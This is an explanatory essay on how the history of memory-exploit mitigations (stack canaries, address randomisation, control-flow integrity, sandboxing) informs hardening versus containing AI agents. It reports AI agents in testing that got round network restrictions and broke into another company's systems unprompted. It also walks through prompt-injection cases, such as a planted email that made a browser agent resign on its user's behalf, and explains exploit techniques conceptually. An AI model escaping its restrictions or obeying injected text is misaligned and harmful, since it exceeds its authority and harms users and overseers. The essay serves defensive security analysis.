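# What the history of exploit mitigation predicts for hardening AI models versus containing them

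## Removing flaws, raising the cost of attack, and limiting the damage

Exploit mitigation is a branch of computer security that makes programming flaws harder for attackers to use while leaving the flaws in place. It developed alongside efforts to remove the flaws and to run programs in environments where an attacker who takes one over gains little. Software makers use all three approaches, usually in combination.

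Companies that build artificial intelligence now face a similar choice. Their products run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Many of these models now work as agents, which means they can use tools to read email, browse the web and run code. A developer can train the model to resist manipulation and behave well, or restrict what the surrounding system lets it do. Most developers do some of both and have to decide how much to rely on each. Which software defences held up after attackers adapted to them, and why? How far does that record help developers choose between making AI models more resistant and limiting what they can reach?

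### A flaw in an image parser

A memory-corruption bug is a programming error that lets input overwrite or read parts of a program's memory it should not touch. Suppose an image parser, the part of a program that turns an image file into pixels, reserves room for 100 numbers but copies in however many the file contains. If the file contains 101, the last number overwrites whatever the program stores next to that space. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives a four-line example in the programming language C. An array with room for 100 values sits beside a variable that holds a 5. The program writes a 7 one place past the end of the array, and the 5 becomes a 7, although no line of the code explicitly changes it.

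When triggered by accident, such a bug mostly causes crashes. An exploit is input or code that turns a bug into an effect the attacker wants. *Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2014) breaks this process into steps. The data a program keeps in memory includes pointers, which are numbers that give the location of something else in memory, such as the instructions to run next. If the overrun reaches a pointer to instructions, the attacker can make the program run different ones. For that to work, the attacker must know which address to write, the program must then use the altered pointer, and instructions useful to the attacker must be at that address. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to redirect the program at all. If a neighbouring variable records whether the user is an administrator, changing it may be enough.

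Flaws of this kind still turn up in current products. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.6.2 and iPadOS 18.6.2* (2025) describes one in ImageIO, the component that handles images on iPhones and iPads. A malicious image could make ImageIO write outside the memory set aside for it, and Apple had a report that someone may already have used the flaw against "specific targeted individuals".

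Bug elimination means removing flaws from software, one at a time or a whole class at once. Apple removed a single flaw by improving the bounds check. Removing the whole class requires a memory-safe language, which prevents access outside the reserved space without relying on the programmer to remember the check. Meta (2026) did this with the library that WhatsApp uses to inspect incoming media files, replacing 160,000 lines of C++ with 90,000 lines of the memory-safe language Rust. Rust still allows sections of code marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for preventing such access, so the protection is only as good as the review of those sections.

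A mitigation leaves the bug in place but makes it harder to exploit. One of the oldest puts a secret number between the reserved space and the pointer. An overrun that reaches the pointer overwrites the secret number first, and the program detects the change and shuts down before using the pointer. Szekeres and colleagues put the loss of speed at typically under 1 percent, which largely explains why the technique spread. The user still loses the running program, whereas a proper fix would let the program reject the bad file and carry on. The protection also assumes that the attacker does not know the secret and that the overrun cannot skip over it. An attack that breaks either assumption is a bypass, meaning that it succeeds even though the defence is switched on. For decades, defenders have added mitigations against memory corruption and attackers have found ways to bypass them.

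Containment limits what a component can reach or do, so that it causes less harm if it misbehaves or an attacker compromises it. An image parser, for example, only needs to receive a file and return pixels. Under the principle of least privilege, which gives each component only the access its task requires, it should not be able to read the user's passwords. The developer therefore runs it in a sandbox, a restricted environment for untrusted code. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (2020) describes sandboxing libjpeg and libpng, the libraries that decode JPEG and PNG images. A malicious image may still take over the decoder, but the sandbox limits what the attacker can reach from there.

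A reference monitor checks every request from an untrusted program against a policy before allowing it. The monitor and everything else that must work correctly for the system to be secure make up the trusted computing base. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, uses a sandbox to handle PNG images because the format's C decoder has had memory-corruption bugs. A process with few privileges decodes the file and passes plain pixels to a more powerful process, which then only has to read a very simple format. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* concedes that the receiving code could also have memory bugs, since it is written in C++ for speed. The project accepts that risk because the code is small and easy to test. The sandbox reduces the amount of code that must be correct but does not eliminate it.

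Under the rule that gives the document its name, developers may combine no more than two of these: untrustworthy input, an unsafe language and high privilege. They can comply by elimination (switching to a safe language), by containment (dropping the privilege), or by accepting only input from a verified source. Adding a mitigation such as the secret number does not count towards compliance.

### An assistant that reads and sends email

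A language-model assistant that can read a user's inbox and send mail in her name is exposed to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads and the model follows them against the user's interest. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test on its browser agent in which a planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent read the planted email, treated its instructions as genuine, and resigned on the user's behalf.

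In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the problem to the way language models work rather than to a check that a programmer forgot. A database can receive a command separately from the values that go into it, and it will then never run a value as a command. A language model gets a single stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark an email as data and train the model to respect the marking, but nothing enforces this learned boundary.

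Eliminating the flaw would require a model that can never treat text in an email as an instruction. Nobody has built one that can also do general work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities and security companies, lists separating instructions from data as an open problem. Even the definition is unsettled, because people often want an agent to follow instructions it finds, such as those in the manual for a new tool. Restricting an agent's abilities enough does remove the flaw. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees what they return. This keeps injected text in an email from reaching the agent, but it also prevents the agent from summarising an inbox.

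OpenAI's response to the resignation letter was a mitigation. The company had trained a second model to act as the attacker, rewarding it when an injection worked. This attacker could test each attempt on a simulation of the agent, read the agent's reasoning, and revise the text before choosing a final version. OpenAI then trained the agent to ignore the kinds of attack that had succeeded. In its post, OpenAI said that it aimed to "continuously raise the cost of exploitation" and that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

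Containment limits the damage when someone fools the model, but doesn't make the model harder to fool. In the simplest version, the user approves every outgoing message. That would have stopped the resignation, provided she read what she was approving. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that tired people approve unsafe actions, and that even a careful reader can miss data hidden in invisible characters. In another of their designs, the assistant fixes its list of actions before it reads anything from outside. If asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss, it commits to reading the calendar and writing one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry then can't add a second email or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says. And if the user is replying to the attacker, the attacker is the approved recipient, so a hidden instruction can try to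 get private information into the reply.

Information flow control deals with some of what is left. The system labels data by its source or sensitivity and restricts where it can go. For example, if the user's tax documents carry a label, the system refuses to send anything with that label to a stranger, whatever the model proposes. But a model blends everything it reads. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains, the system can currently only assume that an output carries the labels of every input, so before long everything carries every label.

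The image parser needs almost no authority, so it can be contained and still do its job. The email assistant is harder to contain because it is useful for reading private mail and sending messages, and an attacker wants to use that same authority. Under Meta's rule for agents, which is modelled on Chromium's, an agent that handles untrustworthy input, has access to private data and can also act or communicate externally should not work unsupervised within a single session. The email assistant meets all three conditions. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, credits Alex Russell with pointing out the similarity between the browser rule and Willison's own warning about agents, the "lethal trifecta".

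### Who the attacker is

A prompt injection is an outsider's attack on the user, whereas a jailbreak is input from the user that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers do not always distinguish them; Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, for example, use "prompt injection" for hostile text from either source. But the two need different defences. The owner of an email assistant gains nothing by tricking it, since it can do only what she can already do. Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon gains a great deal by tricking a chatbot, and the harm is in the answer itself, so a sandbox around the chatbot's tools does not prevent it.

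The remaining threat is that a model may itself act against its developers' intent, without an outside attacker. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists misaligned instructions and errors that compound over a long task, alongside hostile input, as causes of harmful actions. Some such actions are accidents, but others look more like an attack from within. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got round their network restrictions and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anybody directing them to.

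An image decoder tries to escape its sandbox only if an attacker has taken control of it. For AI models, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends assuming from the start that the model is untrusted, as an operating system does with any program it runs, and that it may attack the trusted computing base. The security policy then applies whether a forbidden request comes from an injection, a mistake or the model's own aims.

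### What hardening and containment mean for a model

Model hardening means training a model, or adding learned classifiers around it, so that it resists attack or misbehaves less often. These classifiers are separate models that screen the main model's inputs or outputs. They belong with hardening because they too are trained models, and an attacker can fool them in the same way. Some authors instead group them with system-level defences because they sit outside the main model.

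Hardening can aim to eliminate a flaw. A training method that made a model incapable of following injected instructions would remove that whole class of flaw, much as Rust does for overruns. So far, hardening has mostly worked as mitigation. Training makes attacks fail more often, but the underlying weakness remains, and another phrasing may get through. Security writers often use "mitigate" more broadly, for any remedy. For example, David C writes that developers can properly mitigate SQL injection, a database attack in which data runs as a command, referring to the use of a separate channel for values, which removes the flaw.

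Containment applies directly to AI models. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* extends the browser's existing rule to them: a model that processes complex untrusted data must run in a sandbox, like any other code in an unsafe language. The guidelines add that if an attacker controls any of a model's input, developers must assume that the attacker controls all of its output. The containment policy for an assistant is harder to write than one for an image decoder because it depends on what the user has just asked for, whereas a decoder's policy hardly varies from one picture to the next.

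### When a defence has paid off

The most obvious sign is fewer successful attacks. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites, after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. Laboratory counts need more care, because a filter that blocks every attack in a published collection may stop nobody who has studied the filter. The figure that matters is how many adaptive attacks succeed, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the defence.

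A defence can also help by making attacks more expensive, even if it makes none impossible. Apple's notice may be an example. Apple describes the suspected attack as "extremely sophisticated" and aimed at specific individuals, as one would expect if exploits had become too expensive to use on ordinary people, though it gives no price. The cost of an attack is harder to measure than a success rate, and it can fall suddenly when someone automates the work.

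Containment is measured by how much it limits the damage from a successful attack. The test is to give an attacker control of a component and see what else they can reach. If a decoder is compromised as often as before but no longer exposes the user's files, containment has improved, though a count of compromised decoders would not show it.

The last kind of success is a guarantee under stated assumptions. For the assistant that fixes its plan in advance, the guarantee is that no text in an email can make it take an action outside the plan, as long as the software that enforces the plan works and every action passes through it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states that such guarantees depend on the policy, a correctly working trusted computing base and checks that nothing can bypass. Attackers therefore target these assumptions. A guarantee can also be sound but cover too little,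 as in the example of the boss with the rewritten schedule.

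## The attempt to remove every bug, 1972 to 2006

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, some of them from terminals in unsecured areas. It commissioned a civilian contractor, James Anderson, to work out how. According to Digital Guardian's *A Tribute to a Change Agent*, Anderson was concerned with the "malicious user threat", in which someone with a legitimate account exploits a flaw in the operating system to take control of it.

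At the time, analysts tested a system by breaking into it, and engineers then patched the holes the analysts had used. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) objected that this method could show that a system was insecure but never that it was secure, because nobody knew how many holes were left. Later experience supported his objection, and *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (1994) describes the method, called "penetrate and patch", as unending in most cases.

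### Building systems correct from the start

Anderson's alternative was a reference monitor that met three conditions: no program could tamper with it, no request could go around it, and it was small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The rest of the system could then contain any number of bugs without letting a user read files above her clearance. This design combined bug elimination with containment, because engineers would remove every flaw from the monitor so that it could limit the damage from flaws elsewhere.

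In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder turned this kind of thinking into general advice. Their paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles, including least privilege, complete mediation (check every access) and economy of mechanism (keep the design simple enough to inspect line by line). Researchers were looking for ways to exclude flaws systematically, but they wrote that "no complete method" yet existed for large general-purpose systems.

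They also considered an idea from physical security, the work factor, which compares the effort needed to break a lock with the resources a thief has. They thought it fitted computers badly because a direct attack on a correct protection mechanism may be logically impossible. The attacker then has to look for a mistake in the code, and nobody could reliably estimate how long that would take. Later mitigations depend on estimates of this kind.

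The US Department of Defense made the programme official in 1983 with its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. Government evaluators graded products from D, the lowest, to A1, the highest. A C2 rating required features such as individual logins, control over who could open a file, and a log of what users did. For A1, the developer had to write a mathematical specification of the design and prove that it obeyed the security policy. The proof covered only the design, and the developer argued less formally that the code matched it.

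Honeywell's SCOMP became the first A1 system in the mid-1980s, and very few followed. Digital Equipment Corporation worked for much of the decade on a verified kernel (the core of an operating system) for its VAX computers. The kernel was already running at test sites when Digital cancelled the product in 1990, largely because it expected too few sales.

Verification suited small programs that rarely changed, but commercial vendors competed by adding features. An evaluation could take years, and by then the vendor was selling a newer version that needed its own evaluation. Buyers outside the military had little reason to pay for evaluated products, and government buyers often chose ordinary ones too. Many vendors aimed for a C2 rating, which showed that a product had certain security features but gave little assurance that its code was free of exploitable bugs. Microsoft's Windows NT 4.0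 received a C2 rating in 1999, and by 2003 a public database listed 111 vulnerabilities in it.

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege had become a staple of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". A reference monitor depends most on those last two principles.

### Worms and the return of bug-hunting

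In November 1988 a self-copying program written by a graduate student, Robert Morris, spread to an estimated 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet. It spread partly through a memory-corruption bug in a service that answered queries about users. The US government responded by funding an emergency coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. During the 1990s penetrate and patch resumed with thousands of participants, as researchers began to publish bugs on open mailing lists, partly to force vendors to fix them.

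The attempt to remove every bug did not prevent the next worms. In July 2001 Code Red infected more than 350,000 machines in less than a day through a bug in Microsoft's web server. In January 2003 Slammer reached most of the machines it could infect within about ten minutes, through a bug in Microsoft's database server. Microsoft had published fixes a month before Code Red and six months before Slammer, but many owners had not installed them.

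Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told all staff in a January 2002 memo to put security ahead of new features. The company stopped most new work on Windows for about two months while thousands of engineers took security training and reviewed old code. By 2004 it had turned the exercise into a mandatory process, the Security Development Lifecycle. Designers had to list how an attacker might misuse a feature before anyone wrote the code for it. Tools scanned the code for known types of mistakes, testers fed programs malformed input, and a security team reviewed each product before release. Steven Lipner, who helped lead this work, had earlier managed the cancelled VAX project.

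Microsoft reported that Windows Server 2003 needed fewer than half as many serious security bulletins as Windows 2000 over a comparable period after release. The improvement can't be credited to bug-hunting alone, because the company had also switched more features off by default and compiled the system with a mitigation against buffer overruns.

### Rescorla's challenge

By then the industry was spending heavily on finding bugs, and Eric Rescorla asked whether the effort was achieving anything. His argument in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) starts with a researcher who has found a bug that, as far as anyone knows, nobody else has. If she discloses it, the vendor issues a fix, attackers learn about the bug at the same moment, and they break into machines whose owners are slow to patch. Call the cost of those break-ins *C*<sub>pub</sub>. If she keeps quiet, there may be no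 cost at all. But with some probability *p* an attacker finds the same bug and uses it in secret, at a cost *C*<sub>priv</sub>, before it becomes public and causes the first cost as well. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected damage only if

*p* × (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>

If secret use does half as much damage as public use, for example, *p* has to exceed two thirds. Rescorla then set an upper limit on *p*. If people find bugs in random order, the chance that someone rediscovers a given bug is at most the number of bugs that people will ever find divided by the number that exist. When very many bugs exist, that fraction is close to zero.

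Suppose defenders find and fix 100 bugs in a program that has 200. An attacker who already holds one of the 200, picked at random, has a 50 percent chance of losing it. Finding another takes him twice as long as before, because half as many bugs are left. If the program has 20,000 bugs instead, the same 100 fixes give him a 0.5 percent chance of losing the one he holds, and a search that used to take ten days takes a little over an hour longer. Defenders know how many bugs they fixed but not how many there were, so they can tell the two programs apart only by seeing whether bugs become harder to find.

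Rescorla looked for that slowdown in ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities. He followed four operating systems from their release: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a reliable decline in the rate of discovery. He then grouped 1,391 bugs by the year in which they had entered the software, and of the four years he tested only 1999 showed a clear fall. Pooling all the data exaggerates any decline, because recent programs cannot yet have old bugs. Even so, the curve he fitted implies that half the bugs would still be undiscovered after 2.8 years. (The paper itself gives 2.5 years in one place and about three and a half in another.)

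Rescorla concluded that the evidence did not justify the effort, and suggested moving some of it to faster patching and recovery. His claim was narrower than the paper's title suggests, since it concerned the routine publication of new examples of known kinds of bug. He allowed that research into new classes of flaw, automated discovery and defences might well be worthwhile. He also did not settle what happens if a vendor can fix a bug without revealing it.

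The most direct objection was to the assumption of random order. In a mailing-list exchange in June 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon said that in his experience, the bugs he found were the ones other people were likely to find. Rescorla replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that had not been studied enough. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in an essay calling full disclosure a "damned good idea", objected to secrecy for a different reason, doubting that companies would spend money fixing bugs the public didn't know about.

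### The OpenBSD study

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tested Rescorla's finding with better data. ICAT often failed to record that older versions of a program contained a bug, which made it hard to say how old the bug was. Ozment and Schechter instead studied OpenBSD, a free operating system, and traced each vulnerability by hand to the version that introduced it. They chose OpenBSD because its complete history of changes is public and its developers had long put security first. If even OpenBSD was not improving, less careful projects presumably weren't either.

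The study covered fifteen versions over seven and a half years, from May 1998 to November 2005, and 140 vulnerabilities. Of these, 87 were already present in the first version studied, and Ozment and Schechter called them foundational. Reports of foundational vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and the decline was statistically significant by the end of the sixth year. Of the seven statistical models they tried, one fitted the data and predicted it acceptably. Under that model, the expected rate of reports fell from one every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end. The model also estimated that people had found 67.6 percent of the foundational vulnerabilities, which would leave roughly 40 undiscovered.

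The number of undiscovered vulnerabilities was therefore falling, which Rescorla had been unable to show, but it was falling slowly. Half of the foundational vulnerabilities reported during the study had gone unreported for at least 2.6 years, which is close to Rescorla's best case. The two papers differ far more on whether there is a trend than on how fast bugs disappear.

Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking for bugs, so fewer reports might mean fewer bugs or fewer people searching. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) give some reason to worry about this in *Software Security Economics*, where they found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's software and the Apache Tomcat server rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. Ozment and Schechter also sometimes had to count a bundle of fixes from an outside supplier as one vulnerability,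 which could make the decline look steeper than it was. On the other hand, their count did not reflect the mitigations OpenBSD had added, which made the remaining bugs less dangerous.

A longer record supports the same conclusion. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both projects became less vulnerable over time, though later developers did not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones.

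### Sparse or dense

The same question came up in 2014, in a debate over whether the US government should stockpile bugs for spying or report them to vendors. Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, wrote that the answer depended on how common vulnerabilities are. Every fix helps if they are sparse, but he thought they were plentiful. In that case, American and Chinese agencies would mostly find different ones, and fixing those the Americans found would hardly slow the Chinese down.

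Dan Geer, a security researcher at In-Q-Tel, the US intelligence agencies' investment fund, took up the question that August in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik* (Geer, 2014). He pointed out that removing one bug from six is a clear improvement, while removing one from six thousand has "no detectable value". He believed vulnerabilities were scarce enough for the United States to buy them all, at ten times any competing bid, and publish them. If he was wrong about their scarcity, the scheme would only raise costs for vendors and taxpayers.

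The disagreement was smaller than it looks, because Schneier thought some bugs were much easier to find than others, so people wouldn't find them in random order. Two parties independently found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, within two days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for two years. In the program with 20,000 bugs, suppose 100 are easy and everybody finds those first. Fixing those 100 stops every attacker who can't find a hard one, even though 19,900 bugs remain. Schneier therefore favoured fixing almost everything, and he expected the largest gains from tools that find and fix whole classes of bugs. Memory-safe languages later did this for memory corruption.

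Evidence on rediscovery was scarce until 2017. That year, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined 207 undisclosed vulnerabilities and their exploits. A private group, which RAND called BUSBY, had collected them between 2002 and 2016. According to Ablon's presentation of the results, a vulnerability lasted an average of 6.9 years before it became publicly known. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7 percent of the vulnerabilities the group was holding. Over the full 14 years the figure was 40 percent, so a rediscovery rate means little without its time span.

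These figures support Rescorla's belief that two parties seldom find the same bug, but they come from one group's collection and may not be typical. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown of Exodus, a company that had supplied an exploit to law enforcement, put the average life closer to one year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* objected that RAND counted bugs that became public, whereas the risk to a government that keeps a bug secret is that a foreign agency finds it and keeps it secret too. The figures also don't show how many bugs there are in total. Ablon concluded that vulnerabilities may be dense, or may just be hard to find. She advised defenders to consider mitigation and containment as well as better ways of finding bugs.

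Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) offered a way out of the dilemma. It argued that bugs are sparse and each fix counts in a program that experts study closely, such as Chrome, but that the world has an enormous amount of code and keeps adding more. Geer (2017), writing with Jon Callas, raised the same possibility and added that once a vendor stops developing a program, every bug fixed reduces the number left. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argued, more pessimistically, that any modern software in use always has more vulnerabilities to find.

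OpenBSD fits Errata Security's account fairly well. While volunteers were working through the foundational bugs, developers added or altered about 11 million lines of code, introducing at least 53 new vulnerabilities. The total number of bugs falls only if people remove them faster than programmers add them. A safer language slows the addition of bugs, and the AI systems that began finding bugs in large numbers in 2026 speed up their removal. Geer had already noticed in 2014 that machines were writing some web applications, flaws included. He thought this might change his analysis but could not say in which direction.

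## Mitigations and the bypasses that followed, 1997 to 2026

While vendors fixed bugs one at a time, some researchers assumed that many bugs would never go away and looked for ways to make them less useful to attackers. Four of the resulting mitigations became standard: stack canaries, non-executable memory, address randomisation and control-flow integrity. Each interferes with a different part of an exploit. A canary reveals that an overrun has reached a pointer. Non-executable memory stops the program from running instructions the attacker supplied. Randomisation hides the address the attacker needs, and control-flow integrity checks a pointer just before the program follows it.

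### Stack canaries

When one function in a program calls another, the program stores a return address that marks where to resume afterwards. This address sits in a region of memory called the stack, close to the called function's variables, so an overrun in one of those variables can overwrite it. Crispin Cowan's *StackGuard* (1997), posted to the Bugtraq security mailing list that December, announced a defence that modified the compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine instructions. The modified compiler made every function place a secret number, called a canary, next to its return address and check it before returning. The change took fewer than 100 lines, and developers only had to recompile their programs.

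*StackGuard*, a 1998 paper by Cowan, Pu and colleagues, states that the canary check assumes nothing alters the return address without also altering the canary. The researchers knew this was false in general, because a stray pointer can write anywhere, but it holds for a simple overrun, which can only write consecutive bytes. They expected attacks that skip over the canary to be rare, and they made the canary harder to guess by choosing new random values each time a program started.

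They then tried real exploits against programs that ran with full administrator rights, and StackGuard stopped all of them. One exploit overwrote a pointer other than the return address, and it failed only because the canary had shifted the layout of the stack, which an attacker could allow for. The day after the announcement, Tim Newsham (1997) had objected on the mailing list that StackGuard protected only the return address. Cowan agreed that code without overruns would be better, but expected buggy code from vendors "for quite some time to come".

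A stronger version of StackGuard locked the return address against all writes, but only the weaker, faster version spread. The lock covered a whole page of memory, so writing any other value on that page took about 1,800 times as long as usual.

Microsoft's *Software defense mitigating stack corruption vulnerabilities* (2013) acknowledged that its stack canary still did nothing against a write aimed directly at a chosen address, or against an overrun in the opposite direction. But it also reported that successful exploits of stack flaws had fallen to a handful. According to a news report carried by Vulners, Matt Miller, a security engineer at Microsoft, said the company saw no stack-corruption exploits in 2014. He credited bug removal as well as mitigations. Attackers had moved to use-after-free bugs, which canaries do not stop. In these bugs, a program keeps using memory after releasing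 it for reuse.

### Non-executable memory

In most early exploits, the attacker's input filled a variable with machine code and then changed the return address to point to it. Non-executable memory prevents this by making each page either writable or executable, but never both, so the processor will not run anything that arrived as data. Early versions were slow on Intel-type chips that could not mark individual pages as non-executable. Once processors supported this marking, the slowdown almost disappeared.

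This defence works only if an attacker needs new instructions. A return-to-libc attack redirects the program to a function it has already loaded, typically from the standard C library. Hovav Shacham's 2007 paper on return-oriented programming extended the idea from whole functions to fragments a few instructions long, each ending in a return that lets the attacker link it to the next. Szekeres and colleagues note that a large library usually contains enough fragments to carry out any computation, and that researchers have built tools to assemble them automatically. Non-executable memory can't block such an attack, because a program must be able to run its own code.

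Non-executable memory still blocked the simplest kind of exploit in most programs. Browsers remained a partial exception because they translate JavaScript into machine code while a page runs, which requires memory that is first writable and then executable. In other programs, an attacker now had to know where the useful code fragments were.

### Address randomisation

The Slammer worm could use identical code against 75,000 database servers because the addresses it needed were the same on many machines, according to Shmatikov's *Address Space Layout Randomization*. Address randomisation moves a program's code and data to a random position each time the program starts. It performs no checks and relies on the attacker not knowing the layout and on wrong guesses crashing the program.

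With *n* random bits there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> equally likely positions, so a blind guess succeeds with probability *p* = 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>. The probability that *k* independent guesses all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) tested this protection on a 32-bit Linux machine. The machine ran PaX, a security extension that used 16 random bits to place shared libraries, which gave 65,536 possible positions. They attacked an Apache web server to which they had added a flaw modelled on a real one. Their attack required guessing only the position of the C library, whereas earlier attacks of this type also required guessing a position on the stack. Whenever a wrong guess crashed one of Apache's processes, the server started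 another with the same layout, so no position had to be tried twice. The attack needed an average of 32,768 guesses and took an average of 216 seconds.

Each failed guess against a fixed layout rules out one position, so after *k* different guesses the chance of having succeeded is *k*/2<sup>*n*</sup>. If the server picks a new layout after every crash, failures rule nothing out and the formula for independent guesses applies. The average number of guesses then rises from about half of 2<sup>*n*</sup> to 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Changing the layout, however often, therefore at most doubles the average length of the attack, which is equivalent to adding one random bit.

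Extra bits help far more. The test ran at about 150 guesses a second, and the table applies that rate to larger numbers of bits.

| Random bits | Possible positions | Chance that 65,536 independent guesses succeed | Average time, fixed layout | Average time, new layout after each crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 63% | 3.6 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| 28 | 268 million | 0.024% | 10 days | 20 days |
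| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 0.000006% | 115 years | 230 years |

Shacham and colleagues thought the most promising remedy was a move to 64-bit machines, which have room for 28 bits or more of randomness. Ten days of constant crashes also give an administrator time to notice the attack. On the 32-bit server, even an administrator who noticed it could only take the server offline, which would deny service to its users, or leave it running, which would let the guessing continue.

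The formula gives a different result for a worm that makes only one guess at each machine. Against 75,000 machines with 16 random bits each, the worm has a 68 percent chance of getting into at least one, and on average it gets into about one. Without randomisation, it could get into all of them. But a worm can also keep guessing at the same machine, and Shacham and colleagues concluded that 16 bits would only slow its spread slightly.

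This arithmetic assumes the attacker guesses blindly. If a bug lets her read an address from the running program, she no longer has to guess, however many random bits there are. PaX moved each area of memory as a block, so a single leaked address revealed the position of everything in that area. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits for flaws catalogued in 2011 and 2012, in products including Adobe Flash, Firefox and Internet Explorer. Each combined a leak with return-oriented programming to defeat both randomisation and non-executable memory. In a browser, the attacker's own script can read the leaked address and finish building the exploit on the victim's machine.

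Researchers responded by shuffling code more finely, down to individual functions and instructions. *On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* (Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, 2026) explains that this also fails once an attacker can read memory, because she can read the shuffled code and find the fragments' new positions. Making the code unreadable prevents this, but the program's data still contains pointers to code, and these reveal enough for her to reuse whole functions. According to the paper, researchers took more than a decade to show that randomising code could not by itself stop code reuse.

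Randomisation with enough bits means the attacker needs a leak as well as a way to redirect the program. One bug sometimes provides both; otherwise she has to find a second.

### Control-flow integrity

Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced control-flow integrity in 2005. It is designed to work even when an attacker has overwritten a pointer and knows every address. Before following a pointer to code, the program checks the destination against a list of permitted ones that the compiler worked out from the source code. It relies on the permitted destinations being of little use to the attacker.

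This works better when the lists are shorter. Computing short lists requires analysing the whole program at once, but most programs load separately compiled libraries. Practical versions therefore merged the lists, so a call through a pointer could reach any function that the program ever refers to by address. Returns had a similar problem, because a function called from 50 places has 50 permitted places to return to, although only one is correct at any moment.

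In 2014 and 2015, several research groups showed that attackers could still build exploits despite these loose lists. An attacker who can no longer jump into the middle of a function can chain together whole functions, each of which the check permits. Jacobs and colleagues note that many exploits remain possible with whole functions alone, especially in C++ programs, which tend to contain many small functions.

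The strict version for returns is a shadow stack, which keeps a second copy of every return address for the program to compare with the first. Intel has since built one into its processors, along with a check that jumps through pointers land only at marked entry points. Jacobs and colleagues count the shadow stack combined with FineIBT, a finer version of the entry-point check, among the strongest forms of control-flow integrity in use. An attacker who faces both can still change data other than code pointers, such as the variable that records whether a user is an administrator. Researchers have shown that in some programs, corrupting such data is enough to perform arbitrary computation while the program makes only permitted jumps and returns.

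### Why stronger defences went undeployed

Enforcing complete memory safety would stop all of these attacks at the start, and researchers had built a defence that did this for C programs well before 2013. It more than doubled the programs' average running time. Szekeres and colleagues compared it with weaker defences, using the slowdowns that each defence's developers had reported.

| Defence | Average slowdown | Worst slowdown | In wide use by 2013 | What still got through |
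|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | about 0% | 5% | yes | direct overwrites |
| Non-executable memory | 0% | 0% | yes | code reuse |
| Randomisation, libraries only | 0% | 0% | yes | leaked addresses |
| Randomisation, whole program, 32-bit | 10% | 26% | no | leaked addresses |
| Shadow stack, in software | 5% | 12% | no | corrupted function pointers |
| Original control-flow integrity | 16% | 45% | no | loose checks on returns |
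| Complete memory safety | 116% | 300% | no | nothing in this class |

"SoK: Eternal War in Memory" (2013) concluded that defences that slow programs by more than about 10 percent tend not to be widely adopted. Some in the industry put the limit at 5 percent, as did the rules of a Microsoft contest for new defences. The 10 percent figure describes past adoption only roughly, because developers had measured their defences on different programs and machines. Linux shows the effect of such slowdowns on adoption. Most distributions randomised the addresses of libraries but left the main program at a fixed address, because moving it slowed programs by about 10 percent on 32-bit machines. An attacker therefore already knew where some of the code was.

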